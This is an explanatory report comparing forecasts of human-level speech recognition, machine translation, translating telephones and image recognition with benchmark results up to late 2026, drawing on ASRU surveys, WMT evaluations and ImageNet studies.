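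Children, older people and speakers with regional accents are also hard for recognisers to transcribe. *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* found that nine recent systems from large technology companies lost accuracy on such speakers. But people may find them harder to understand too. Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, therefore played recordings of Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers to native Dutch listeners. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners and sometimes better. People and machines differed slightly depending on the speaker's age and accent, and the researchers still recommend making recognisers more robust to both.

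For an earlier thesis, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) asked 20 adults to transcribe 40 sentences spoken by children aged 7 to 11. The adults had an error rate of 17.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for a Google recogniser designed for telephone speech and 18.5 percent for a university system. Neither difference from the adults was statistically significant, but with only 40 sentences, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The two sentences that listeners found hardest also came from the same nine-year-old.

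The adults could also hear each sentence only once. In a trial beforehand, one participant had an error rate of 20.4 percent after a single hearing and 13.7 percent when allowed to listen up to three times. Some of that improvement must have come from having done the test before, but replaying a recording clearly helps. Huisman chose a single hearing because people in conversation can't replay what someone says. Professional transcribers can replay recordings, so a machine that matches these listeners may not match a transcriber.

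### Transcription in late 2026

According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, the best systems now average an error rate of about 4.4 percent on a range of standard tests. The rate is about 2 percent for read speech and 5 to 12 percent for spontaneous speech. Lippmann cites average error rates of 1.9 and 2.6 percent for individual native listeners on business news read aloud. The recordings differ, but machines and people now seem roughly level on read speech.

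Radio is one of the few kinds of everyday speech with a recent comparison between machine and human transcribers. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares machine transcripts of about nine hours of American broadcasts with human ones. The machine's error rate was 5.14 percent. When a second person independently transcribed 100 of the 600 clips, the two human versions differed by 2.57 percent, half the machine's rate but a gap of only two or three words in every hundred.

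Noise still causes many errors. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of 40 systems, the ten best had error rates of 2.6 to 4.0 percent on speech with background music, but 12.5 to 19.5 percent on speech with background noise. A system with an excellent score on clean recordings can therefore still get one word in six wrong in noise. These figures don't show that machines are worse than people, because people also make more mistakes in noise.

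Accuracy also depends on the subject of the conversation. In *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which uses real-world recordings, the error rate of Google's Chirp 3 on English ranged from 6 to 28 percent depending on the subject. The test includes some speech recorded from a distance and occasional overlap between speakers, but excludes recordings in which severe noise or constant overlap made most of the speech unintelligible. It therefore provides little evidence of how recognisers perform in the conditions in which they failed in CHiME-6. The tests by Patman and Chodroff, Huisman and colleagues, and Aldholmi don't cover several people talking at once across a room either.

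Average error rates also hide large differences between speakers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* found a larger gap between native and non-native speakers of English than between standard American and other regional accents. Beaver, writing in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that claims of parity don't match the performance of real applications, especially for non-native speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) attributes one native English speaker's high error rate to a Bradford accent. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study had so few speakers.

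The differences between languages are much larger. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tests systems that transcribe speech as people dictate. Four of them had error rates of 3 to 7 percent in German and 49 to 61 percent in Emirati Arabic. Arabic dialects have no fixed written form, so some of the Arabic errors may be spelling differences, which human transcribers might also disagree about. In Urdu, the same four systems had error rates of 12 to 95 percent, so the choice of system can matter as much as the language.

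*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) tested speech recognition in three Ghanaian languages, Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Even recognisers built for a single language had error rates of 54 to 75 percent. Google's Gemma 3n, a small general-purpose model, did much worse in Ewe and Twi, with rates from 114 to 337 percent. A rate can exceed 100 percent only if the machine adds words, so at 337 percent Gemma 3n must have added more than two words for every word spoken.

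Better recognisers also invent text, but it is harder to notice. In the most difficult conditions of Patman and Chodroff's experiment, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, which a reader would spot at once. Whisper tended to produce complete, grammatical sentences and was more likely than people to fill gaps with completely wrong information, while human listeners more often wrote fragments. The adults in Huisman's experiment likewise left out far more words than either machine.

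The word error rate counts a missing word and a wrong word equally. Suppose a doctor says "take two tablets with food" and the word "two" is inaudible. A person who leaves it out and a machine that prints "ten" have each made one error in five words. But the missing number would prompt a reader to check, while "ten" could lead to an overdose.

People use machine transcription widely despite these faults, partly because it is fast. Modern systems can often transcribe a recording hundreds of times faster than it plays, while IBM's transcribers needed at least 12 hours for each hour of speech. Someone who only wants to search a recording or get the gist of it may accept a few more errors in exchange for that speed.

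### A lenient and a strict date

On a lenient reading, machines reached human-level transcription in 2016. Microsoft's system matched professionals doing their normal work on the field's standard test of conversation, and those professionals are a fair stand-in for the "average human transcriber". The evidence has a serious weakness, because voices from the test also appeared in the training data. But one standard test is enough on this reading, and Microsoft's further improvement in 2017 means that the date doesn't depend on a margin of 0.1 percentage points. Using IBM's best transcriber as the standard would make the date only a year later.

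For single sentences in English with background noise, late 2023 is a better date. OpenAI released Whisper large-v3 that November, and a year later Patman and Chodroff showed that it could match or beat native listeners. This achievement is broader than the Switchboard result because the speakers and noise did not come from a test that developers had spent decades trying to master.

On a strict reading, machines had still not reached the milestone by December 2026. The ASRU statement doesn't limit it to clear recordings or one speaker at a time, and human transcribers also work on meetings and interviews. A fair standard is a competent transcriber who knows the language, since no human transcriber could beat every person in every language. Machines that get more than half the words wrong in Ewe or Dagbani almost certainly fall short of that standard, even without a human score on the same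 recordings.

On the strict reading, machines could soon match people in English alone. The gap on radio broadcasts is small, and some systems already transcribe noisy speech as well as ordinary listeners or better. The main uncertainty is how machines compare with professionals on long conversations with overlapping speech, recorded from across a room. On the strict reading, the 1997 forecast of 2020 was at least six years too early, but the 2021 forecast of 2030 could still prove right.

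## What was expected of machine translation, and when did it arrive?

A telephone that translates conversations has to make sense of speech before it can translate it, so speech researchers had little reason to expect one before accurate transcription. From 2003 the ASRU surveys asked about translation directly. Moore and Marxer report these medians, with the share of "never" answers in brackets:

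| Statement | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating telephones let people without a common language talk | 2030 (6%) | 2040 (11%) | 2035 (0%) | 2034 (0%) |
| Most multilingual people talk to each other through speech translation on a mobile device | – | 2060 (40%) | 2044 (15%) | 2037 (5%) |
| Machines translate a voice as well as a human interpreter | – | – | 2050 (15%) | 2036 (0%) |

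The median forecast for translating telephones was 31 years away in 2009 and 13 years away in 2021. Twelve of the 18 years' difference was time passing, so the forecast date moved six years earlier, from 2040 to 2034. The forecast date for matching an interpreter moved much more, by 14 years between two surveys, though the second survey was very small.

In 2015 the respondents expected translating telephones 15 years before machines that could match an interpreter. In 2021 the gap was two years, so the respondents that year apparently had in mind a telephone that translates nearly as well as an interpreter. As worded, the milestone requires only that the telephones let two people who don't share a language speak to each other, which is much easier.

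The statement about multilingual people concerns adoption, and its wording is odd because people who speak several languages need a translating telephone least.

Moore records that Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, predicted in a 2015 talk that machines would translate a voice as well as a human by 2020. But the median ASRU respondent in 2015 said 2050.

### Deadlines set by research programmes

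Research programmes had set earlier dates. Japan's interpreting-telephony programme, begun in 1987, was planned to last 15 years, which implied a translating telephone by about 2002. In January 1993, researchers in Kyoto, Pittsburgh and Munich demonstrated machine-translated calls between speakers of Japanese, English and German. But the callers could talk only about registering for a conference, a restriction similar to the one that let machines translate weather reports at the time.

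In 2005 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began GALE, a programme to turn Arabic and Chinese text and broadcasts into English. Its final target for text was 95 percent accuracy after about five years. To measure accuracy, an editor made the fewest changes needed for the machine's translation to be fluent and mean the same as a trusted human translation. The evaluators then divided the number of edits by the number of words, so the target allowed one edit per 20 words. Ratings of later systems can't be converted into this measure, so it is hard to say when a system would first have met the target.

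In its strategic agenda of the early 2010s, META-NET, a network of European language-technology researchers, set 2020 as the target date for online services that would reliably translate speech and text among all European languages and the major languages elsewhere.

These dates are weaker evidence of what people expected than the survey answers are. A programme needs an ambitious target to attract funding, and its planners may privately expect to miss it, whereas the ASRU respondents were not seeking funding.

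### How people judge translations

Ratings of translation quality depend on who gives them. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers tended to favour literal machine translations and to mark down human translations that strayed from the wording of a reference, the human translation used as the standard. Raters like these therefore penalise good translators, who often recast a sentence so that it sounds natural.

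WMT, the field's annual comparison of translation systems, now uses raters who know both languages and compare each translation with the original. For most languages, they mark every error as minor or major and then score the passage from 0 to 100. For a few languages, they also sort the errors by type, and a formula converts the errors into a penalty, so a score of 0 is perfect.

Raters also need to see more than one sentence at a time. Chinese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence when it is clear from what came before. A system that translates each sentence separately may then call the same person "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next. A rater would notice this mistake when reading the whole article, but not when judging each sentence alone.

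Automatic scores are cheaper than human ratings but can be badly wrong. In 2025 automatic scoring ranked Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one of the language pairs at WMT, but human raters put it considerably lower in many of them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the system may have scored so well because its developers had used similar automatic scores in training.

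*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used automatic scores to choose the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 150 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian when the task called for Kazakh.

### The parity claim of 2018

Until 2016, Google Translate mostly worked by cutting a sentence into short phrases, looking up likely translations and stitching them together. Google then replaced this system with a neural network that took in the whole sentence before translating it. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016), people rated translations from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old system scored 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese to English, the scores were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. The new system closed most of the gap with human translators in both cases, though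 the test used isolated and fairly simple sentences.

Text translation was in common use before it came close to human quality, presumably because a rough translation is often enough to show what a web page is about. Google said that April, months before this improvement, that more than 500 million people used its translation service.

Microsoft then claimed human parity for Chinese-to-English news translation in March 2018. Hassan and colleagues evaluated the system on the WMT 2017 test set. Raters scored one sentence at a time, and both the best version of the system and the professional translators averaged about 69 out of 100. The system also scored significantly higher than non-professional translators recruited online.

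Other researchers re-tested the claim within months. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translations and the human ones. They showed some translations as single sentences and others as whole articles:

| | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
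| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

On single sentences, the machine's small lead in accuracy was not statistically significant, which is consistent with Microsoft's finding. On whole articles, the human translators were clearly more accurate. In both formats they also led on fluency, which Microsoft's raters had not scored separately.

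Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English news. Translated text tends to be simpler and keeps traces of the original language, so translating it back into English is easier than translating something a Chinese journalist wrote. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling the human and machine translations apart.

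A later joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), concluded that the parity result was due to weaknesses in the test's design, and that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors. Microsoft had followed what was then normal practice, so its result is a fair example of success on one standard test, but it is poor evidence that a newspaper could have replaced its translators.

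At WMT 2019, ratings appeared to show that machines translated as well as people, or better, in three directions between English, German and Russian. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) repeated the comparison with better-qualified raters and more context, and rejected every claim except parity from English to German.

### Machines overtake the reference translations

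WMT later adopted several of the critics' recommendations. By 2025 it used only texts first written in the source language, and raters could see whole documents. These changes should have favoured human translators, but machine translation improved faster.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tracked how the human reference ranked in WMT's most detailed ratings. In 2022 and 2023 it came first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English, the direction Microsoft's claim covered, where it came twelfth of 16 in 2023. In 2024 it came first in none of the three pairs, placing second from Japanese to Chinese and eighth from English to Spanish, while the two references from English to German came sixth and ninth.

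Some of the reference translations were poor, so outscoring them doesn't show that a machine can match a good translation. Raters found at least one error in 87 percent of the passages in the 2023 Chinese-to-English reference. But the 2024 Spanish reference had errors in only 19 percent of passages, the lowest share of any reference, and seven systems still scored higher.

WMT 2025 compared machines with human references in 15 language pairs. The organisers deliberately picked hard passages for three of the subject areas, and agencies supplied the human translations. These are the scores for the 13 pairs rated out of 100:

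| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | +5.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | +2.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | +2.3 |
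| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |

In the other two pairs, human translations ranked first for Japanese to Chinese and tied for first with two systems for English to Korean. Machines therefore led in nine pairs and people in five, with one tie. Picking the best of about 18 systems for each pair slightly favors the machines, but a single system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the human reference in ten pairs.

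The size of each lead is less certain. The Russian reference also scored lowest with two automatic judges, so part of the 12.9-point gap probably reflects a weak human translation. One person rated all the Czech-to-German translations, and one person rated all the English-to-Czech ones. Kocmi and colleagues point out that translators working for WMT don't revise their work as thoroughly as they would for a published book or a sworn document.

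Some of the official ratings for Serbian looked unreliable, so a researcher with experience of human translation re-rated nine translations of each of 40 documents. The new ratings support the main result, with Gemini again making clearly fewer errors than the human translator, who was about level with two other systems. Of the fifteen translations with no errors, seven were Gemini's, five were Shy-hunyuan-MT's and three were human.

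The researcher also marked passages that departed from the original wording but sounded completely natural in Serbian. These made up about 4 percent of the words in the human translation and 3.5 percent in Gemini's. A mid-ranked system had the highest share, at 5.7 percent, but it made many more grammatical mistakes.

### Where people still translate better

The amount of text that systems have to learn from doesn't explain all of these results. There is less of it in Icelandic and Estonian, which have few speakers, but humans also led in Japanese, one of the world's best-documented languages. And Gemini beat the human reference in Bhojpuri, an Indian language with few online resources.

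Systems had a different weakness in Egyptian Arabic. They tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and documents. A reader would understand the result, but the task called for the dialect. The best system was only 1.5 points behind the human reference, but Gemini scored 60.6, and nine of the systems that people rated scored below 4.

The apparent parity between human and machine translation in Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, means very little. Both scored below 10 out of 100, and the systems often wrote Swahili, an unrelated language. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the low human score may reflect problems with the ratings as much as with the translation.

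The kind of text matters too. Fiction received the highest scores in 2025, even though literary translation has a reputation for difficulty. But the English sample was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had not selected its passages for difficulty. Raters who look for errors may also give a high score to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice.

Speech was the hardest to translate. Systems received clips from online videos with machine-made transcripts. These contained mistakes, so a system could translate the transcript perfectly and still get the speaker's meaning wrong. From English to Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. From English to Japanese, the scores were 98.4 and 86.3.

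In separate tests designed to expose weaknesses, leading systems also had trouble with non-standard writing, complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. The same systems do well on ordinary text, so they are brittle.

#### The 2026 results

People did better in the overall results for 2026. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the scores of 44 entries in 16 language pairs, and human translation from scratch came first whether they averaged the scores by passage or by document. Human editing of machine translations came eighth by passage but second by document, because the document average gives much more weight to speech.

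Human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs, so the human average covers a different set of texts from the averages of most systems. English to Japanese, Estonian and Icelandic made up half of those six, and people had already led in all three the year before. The overall ranking therefore doesn't show that people had regained the lead in most languages, and a comparison within each pair would be more informative.

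Comparing machine translation with human translation is also getting harder. According to its task description, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to start from machine output and provided no human reference for many of its 23 language pairs. A reference made by editing a machine translation doesn't show what a person would have written unaided.

An automatic judge built on a language model reached almost the opposite verdict on the human entries. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that the judge ranked edited machine translations first or second in every language pair that had them, while human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The paper suggests that either unedited human work is less polished or the judge penalises translators for moving away from the structure of the original. The human ratings favour the second explanation,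 since people liked the translations from scratch best.

The gap between human and machine translation in 2026 depended on the type of text. Kanojia and colleagues entered a set of translations assembled from seven models. On software text, its scores were indistinguishable from those of people translating from scratch. On news, they were indistinguishable from those of people editing machine output. On speech, it scored 14 points below people translating from scratch.

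Most of that 14-point gap came from the weaker models. On spoken documents, the entry averaged 52.5 when it used a freely downloadable model and 80.1 when it used GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human translators averaged about 83 on the spoken documents they translated. These figures cover different documents and languages, so they show only roughly that the best machines trail people by a few points on speech. The gap may be smaller for models released since the entries closed in July.

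### Translation in ordinary phone calls

According to the companies' announcements, the first translated phone calls came well before the dates forecast in the ASRU surveys. In November 2012, NTT Docomo, Japan's largest mobile operator, launched a service that translated calls between Japanese and several other languages. The median forecast in the survey three years earlier had been 2040.

Microsoft's Skype Translator went live in December 2014 and translated conversations over the internet. According to Moore's timeline, anyone could download the preview from May 2015, and Skype added Japanese in April 2017. The 2015 survey came after the preview had opened to everyone, but its median forecast for translating telephones was still 2035. Respondents must have known about such products and judged that they did not count as translating telephones.

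Phone makers later built translation into ordinary calls. Samsung announced Live Translate with its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024. It worked in 13 languages, and only one of the two callers needed the new phone. Google announced a similar feature for its Pixel 10 in August 2025, and Apple brought one to the iPhone the following month.

An announcement shows that a feature exists, but not how often it works or how many people use it. The WMT speech results are the closest thing to independent evidence of quality, but they omit much of what makes a call difficult to translate. In 2025 the clips lasted 30 to 50 seconds, and systems produced written translations without having to keep up with a speaker.

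In a translated call, delay matters as well as accuracy. A German speaker may put the verb at the end of a long sentence, so a system translating into English must either wait for it, which leaves an awkward silence, or guess. If the guess is wrong, the listener has already heard it.

Errors also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose a system recognises 95 percent of sentences correctly and translates 95 percent of those correctly. About 90 percent of sentences are then both recognised and translated correctly, so two people who exchange 50 sentences will have about five misunderstandings. Friends can repeat themselves, but a patient describing symptoms to a doctor may not notice the error.

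People can therefore use translated calls for simple purposes long before the translation is as good as an interpreter's. But the ASRU statement about multilingual people comes true only if speech translation becomes their usual way of talking to each other, and the feature's presence on new phones is weak evidence that it has. Many of them already share a language, often English, and will probably prefer to use it.

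### When each milestone arrived

By a lenient measure, machine translation of text reached human level in 2018, when Microsoft's system matched professional translators on a standard test using the usual evaluation method of the time. Better evaluation methods reversed that result within months.

By a stricter standard, machine translation arrived in 2024, when systems outscored the human references in all three language pairs that Kim, Park and Kim examined. At WMT in 2025, which used harder passages and whole documents, systems outscored the references in nine of 15 pairs. For news and similar writing between widely used languages, machines now translate about as well as a professional working at normal speed, and often better.

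On a strict reading, the milestone for text had still not been met in December 2026. In the latest results for each language pair, people still did better than machines in Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, and machine translation into Maasai was largely unusable. META-NET's goal for 2020 is also unmet if "reliable" has to apply to all European languages, so its target date was at least six years too early. Counting only the largest European languages, one could reasonably say that the goal was met a few years late.

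By a lenient standard, December 2014 is a reasonable arrival date for translating telephones, because Skype then let people in different countries talk without a common language. Counting the Docomo service would move the date to 2012. Measured against 2014, the forecast from Japan's programme was 12 years too early, while the 2003 and 2009 survey medians were 16 and 26 years too late.

Under a strict definition, a translating telephone should let strangers hold a normal conversation in most major languages without frequent misunderstandings. No published test has shown a system doing this, so the forecasts of 2034 for such a telephone and 2036 for matching a human interpreter are still open. By the same definition, Huang's prediction of 2020 was at least six years too early. The best systems are now close to people on short recordings, so the survey dates seem more likely to be too late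 than too early, but a fair test would compare systems with professional interpreters in long, live conversations.

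## What did vision researchers expect of image recognition?

Vision researchers seem to have had no equivalent of the ASRU surveys, which asked speech researchers the same questions over many years. The 2016 survey asked about a few image tasks, but its respondents were machine learning researchers in general. Otherwise, only statements by individuals survive, and people tend to repeat the forecasts that soon looked silly more than the sensible ones that came true on time. These statements can show how particular researchers reasoned, but not what the typical researcher expected.

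The starting point is better documented. Parikh and Zitnick (2010) found that machines came close to people on contrived sets of photographs but were far behind on more realistic ones, such as indoor scenes.

### Forecasts from 2011 to 2014

In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Andrej Karpathy, who later at Stanford helped to analyse the main image recognition competition, describes sorting 400 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. He classified about 94 percent of them correctly, while the best program managed about 80 percent on the full test. He thought it would be hard for machines to pass 80 percent, though they might reach 85 to 90. The 50,000 training pictures seemed to him too few to contain examples of everything in the test.

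In 2015 he added a note saying that the best score was 95 percent and that his prediction had been "way off". He had measured his own accuracy on only 400 pictures, so it is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, and a score of 95 percent is closer to matching it than beating it.

Karpathy forecast a ceiling rather than a date, so his forecast has no signed error. The benchmark's training set stayed the same size, so a shortage of pictures can't have been the barrier he thought it was. Instead, the method changed when convolutional neural networks, which learn to detect small patterns and combine them into larger ones layer by layer, replaced the technique he had been studying. The speech researchers who expected hidden Markov models to last until 2040 had also misjudged how soon a better method would arrive.

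Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, was gloomier. He discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself while President Obama, behind him, presses a foot on the scale. To see why bystanders are laughing, a viewer must recognise that some of the figures are reflections, know how a scale works, realise that the man can't see the foot and guess how he will feel about the reading. Karpathy wrote that computers were "very, very far" from this. He doubted that giving a clever learning algorithm more images, video and text would be enough. He suspected that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world.

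In March 2023, about ten years after Karpathy's post, OpenAI published examples of its model GPT-4 explaining visual jokes, including a photograph of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port. Karpathy gave no date, so we can't judge whether ten years fits his "very, very far". A few published examples don't show how reliable the model was, but they are evidence against his guess about bodies, because GPT-4 had learned from text and images. His expectation that getting the right training data would be a central problem held up better.

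The most famous forecast of the period was a joke in the xkcd webcomic *Tasks*, published on 24 September 2014. Someone asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photo was taken in a national park, and she says it will take a few hours. Asked to make the app also check whether the photo shows a bird, she says she'll need "a research team and five years". Less than a month later, PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* (2014) reported that the photo-sharing company Flickr had put up a website that did both.

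Flickr said its vision team had spent the previous year or so training a network to recognise more than 1,000 things, including birds. The programmer was therefore right to want a research team, but the technology already existed when the comic appeared. On a lenient reading, her forecast was five years too late. Flickr's announcement gave no error rate, so it can't show whether the forecast was also wrong on a strict reading.

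The comic's hover text describes a forecast that erred in the opposite direction. According to xkcd, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a couple of undergraduates a summer in the 1960s to make a computer identify the objects in a scene, and researchers were still working on it half a century later. The anecdote differs from the written proposal for the project, which Minsky's MIT colleague Seymour Papert wrote in 1966 and which apparently planned for ten students.

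#### The gelato bet

In 2014 the vision researchers Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik made a bet with much more precise terms. It concerned R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. The system first learned to classify pictures from ImageNet, a huge collection that people had labelled by hand, and then learned to find objects in a smaller set, Pascal VOC. Efros thought the ImageNet labels would soon be unnecessary. According to Hays, in *“Unsupervised” Self Supervised Deep Learning*, Malik would owe Efros one gelato if a method matched R-CNN on Pascal VOC by 23 September 2015 "without the use of any extra, human annotations".

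Efros worked on the problem himself, with Carl Doersch and Abhinav Gupta. They cut two patches from a photograph and trained a network to work out which of eight positions the second had occupied relative to the first. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct position is known from where the patches were cut, but the network has to learn something about objects, for instance that a cat's ears are above its eyes. The network also learned to locate patches by their colour distortion, which camera lenses produce differently in different parts of a picture, so the researchers had to remove that clue.

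After this training, the detector scored 46.3 percent on Pascal VOC, compared with 40.7 percent with no prior training and 54.2 percent with ImageNet labels. The puzzle therefore gave about two-fifths of the improvement that the labels gave. Efros lost the bet, and Goyal (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, still described the hope behind it as unfulfilled.

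The hope came true at the end of that year. *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (2019) reported that a network trained without labels made a better starting point for detection on Pascal VOC than one trained with labels, and another group found the same for seven tasks related to detecting or outlining objects. Efros's date was therefore about four years too early, and Hays calls the bet "just a bit premature". The later results met a slightly stricter standard than the bet required, because the researchers compared both kinds of training on newer, better detectors, while Efros only had to match R-CNN.

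### The ImageNet competition

While Karpathy, Efros and Malik were making their forecasts, an annual competition was measuring progress. It began in 2010 and used about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses for each test picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which none of the five was right. The winners' results up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the last from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*:

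| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% |

The 2012 winner, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, made over a third fewer errors than the previous winner. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. Methods built on hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures had stopped improving, at least for that year. A straight line through the first two years' results would have reached an error rate of 16 percent in about 2015. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks.

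ResNet used networks of up to 152 layers. By 2017 the winning entry's error rate was 2.25 percent, and the organisers retired the contest, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

### Where the human error rate came from

The textbook also gives the error rate of a trained human as about 5 percent, a figure that comes from one person, again Karpathy. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) explains that he first planned to pay crowd workers or students to label the pictures, but even colleagues who knew the competition well had error rates of 13 to 15 percent. They kept overlooking some of the 1,000 categories. So he practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute, with 13 example pictures beside each category. His error rate was 5.1 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet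 on the same pictures. A second expert, who had practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0 percent, and nearly half of those errors came from not noticing the right category in the list.

Karpathy later warned that "Human accuracy is not a point", because people make fewer errors when they try harder. He thought a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3 percent. Machines passed the hurried colleagues and the second expert in 2013, Karpathy in 2015, and his estimate for the dedicated group by 2017.

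Microsoft researchers were the first to claim they had beaten Karpathy, reporting an error rate of 4.94 percent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* in February 2015. Their margin was smaller than the uncertainty in Karpathy's own error rate, which is about one percentage point either way because he labelled only 1,500 pictures. ResNet's error rate of 3.57 percent, reported later that year, is below that range.

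In September 2014 the competition's organisers made their own forecast, that people would soon beat the best models only "by use of significant effort, expertise, and time". This came true almost at once, and five months later Karpathy's considerable effort was no longer enough to beat the best model.

People and machines made different mistakes. More than a third of Karpathy's errors came from categories that few people can tell apart, such as the 120 or so breeds of dog. Another quarter came from categories he hadn't realised were available. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and Karpathy made none of these. The network also had more trouble than he did with photo filters, drawings and toys. Beating his overall score therefore depended more on knowing dog breeds than on seeing as well as he did. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* qualifies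 its own result in the same way, noting that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people found trivial. The Microsoft system made no errors in 113 categories but missed 49 percent of letter openers.

A fairer comparison puts human-level accuracy five years later. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people for the task and relabelled 40,000 pictures so that any correct answer counted when a picture showed several things. Only models from 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still 4 percent more accurate than the best model.

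### New photographs of the same objects

Some researchers immediately noticed the gap between the benchmark and everyday vision. For *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, Piekniewski (2016) filmed in the street and in office corridors, ran the videos through a smaller version of ResNet, and concluded that vision was "NOT a solved problem". One person's videos are weak evidence, but two larger tests in 2019 supported his conclusion.

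*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on ImageNet-V2, a set of new pictures collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The cause was probably not that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test pictures, because the newest models would then have lost the most, and they lost the least. Each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures. Shankar and colleagues found that people's lead on object categories grew to 11 percent on the new set, so whatever made the pictures harder affected machines more than people.

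ImageNet pictures come from the web and tend to show a chair, for example, upright and in a room. The second test, *ObjectNet*, varied the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint at random, and performance fell by 40 to 45 percent compared with other benchmarks.

Later models recovered most of that loss. OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions instead of from ImageNet's labels, and Google's CoCa followed in 2022. These figures, which OpenAI and Google published, are the percentages of pictures that a model got right with a single guess:

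| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 32.6 |
| CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 |
| CoCa | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 |

ResNet-101 and CLIP have the same score on ImageNet, but CLIP was right more than twice as often on ObjectNet. A buyer could not have told from the ImageNet score alone which model would work on a photograph of a chair lying on a bed. The brittleness that *ObjectNet* exposed in 2019 had largely gone within about two years, at least on that test, and more varied training data seems to have been the main reason.

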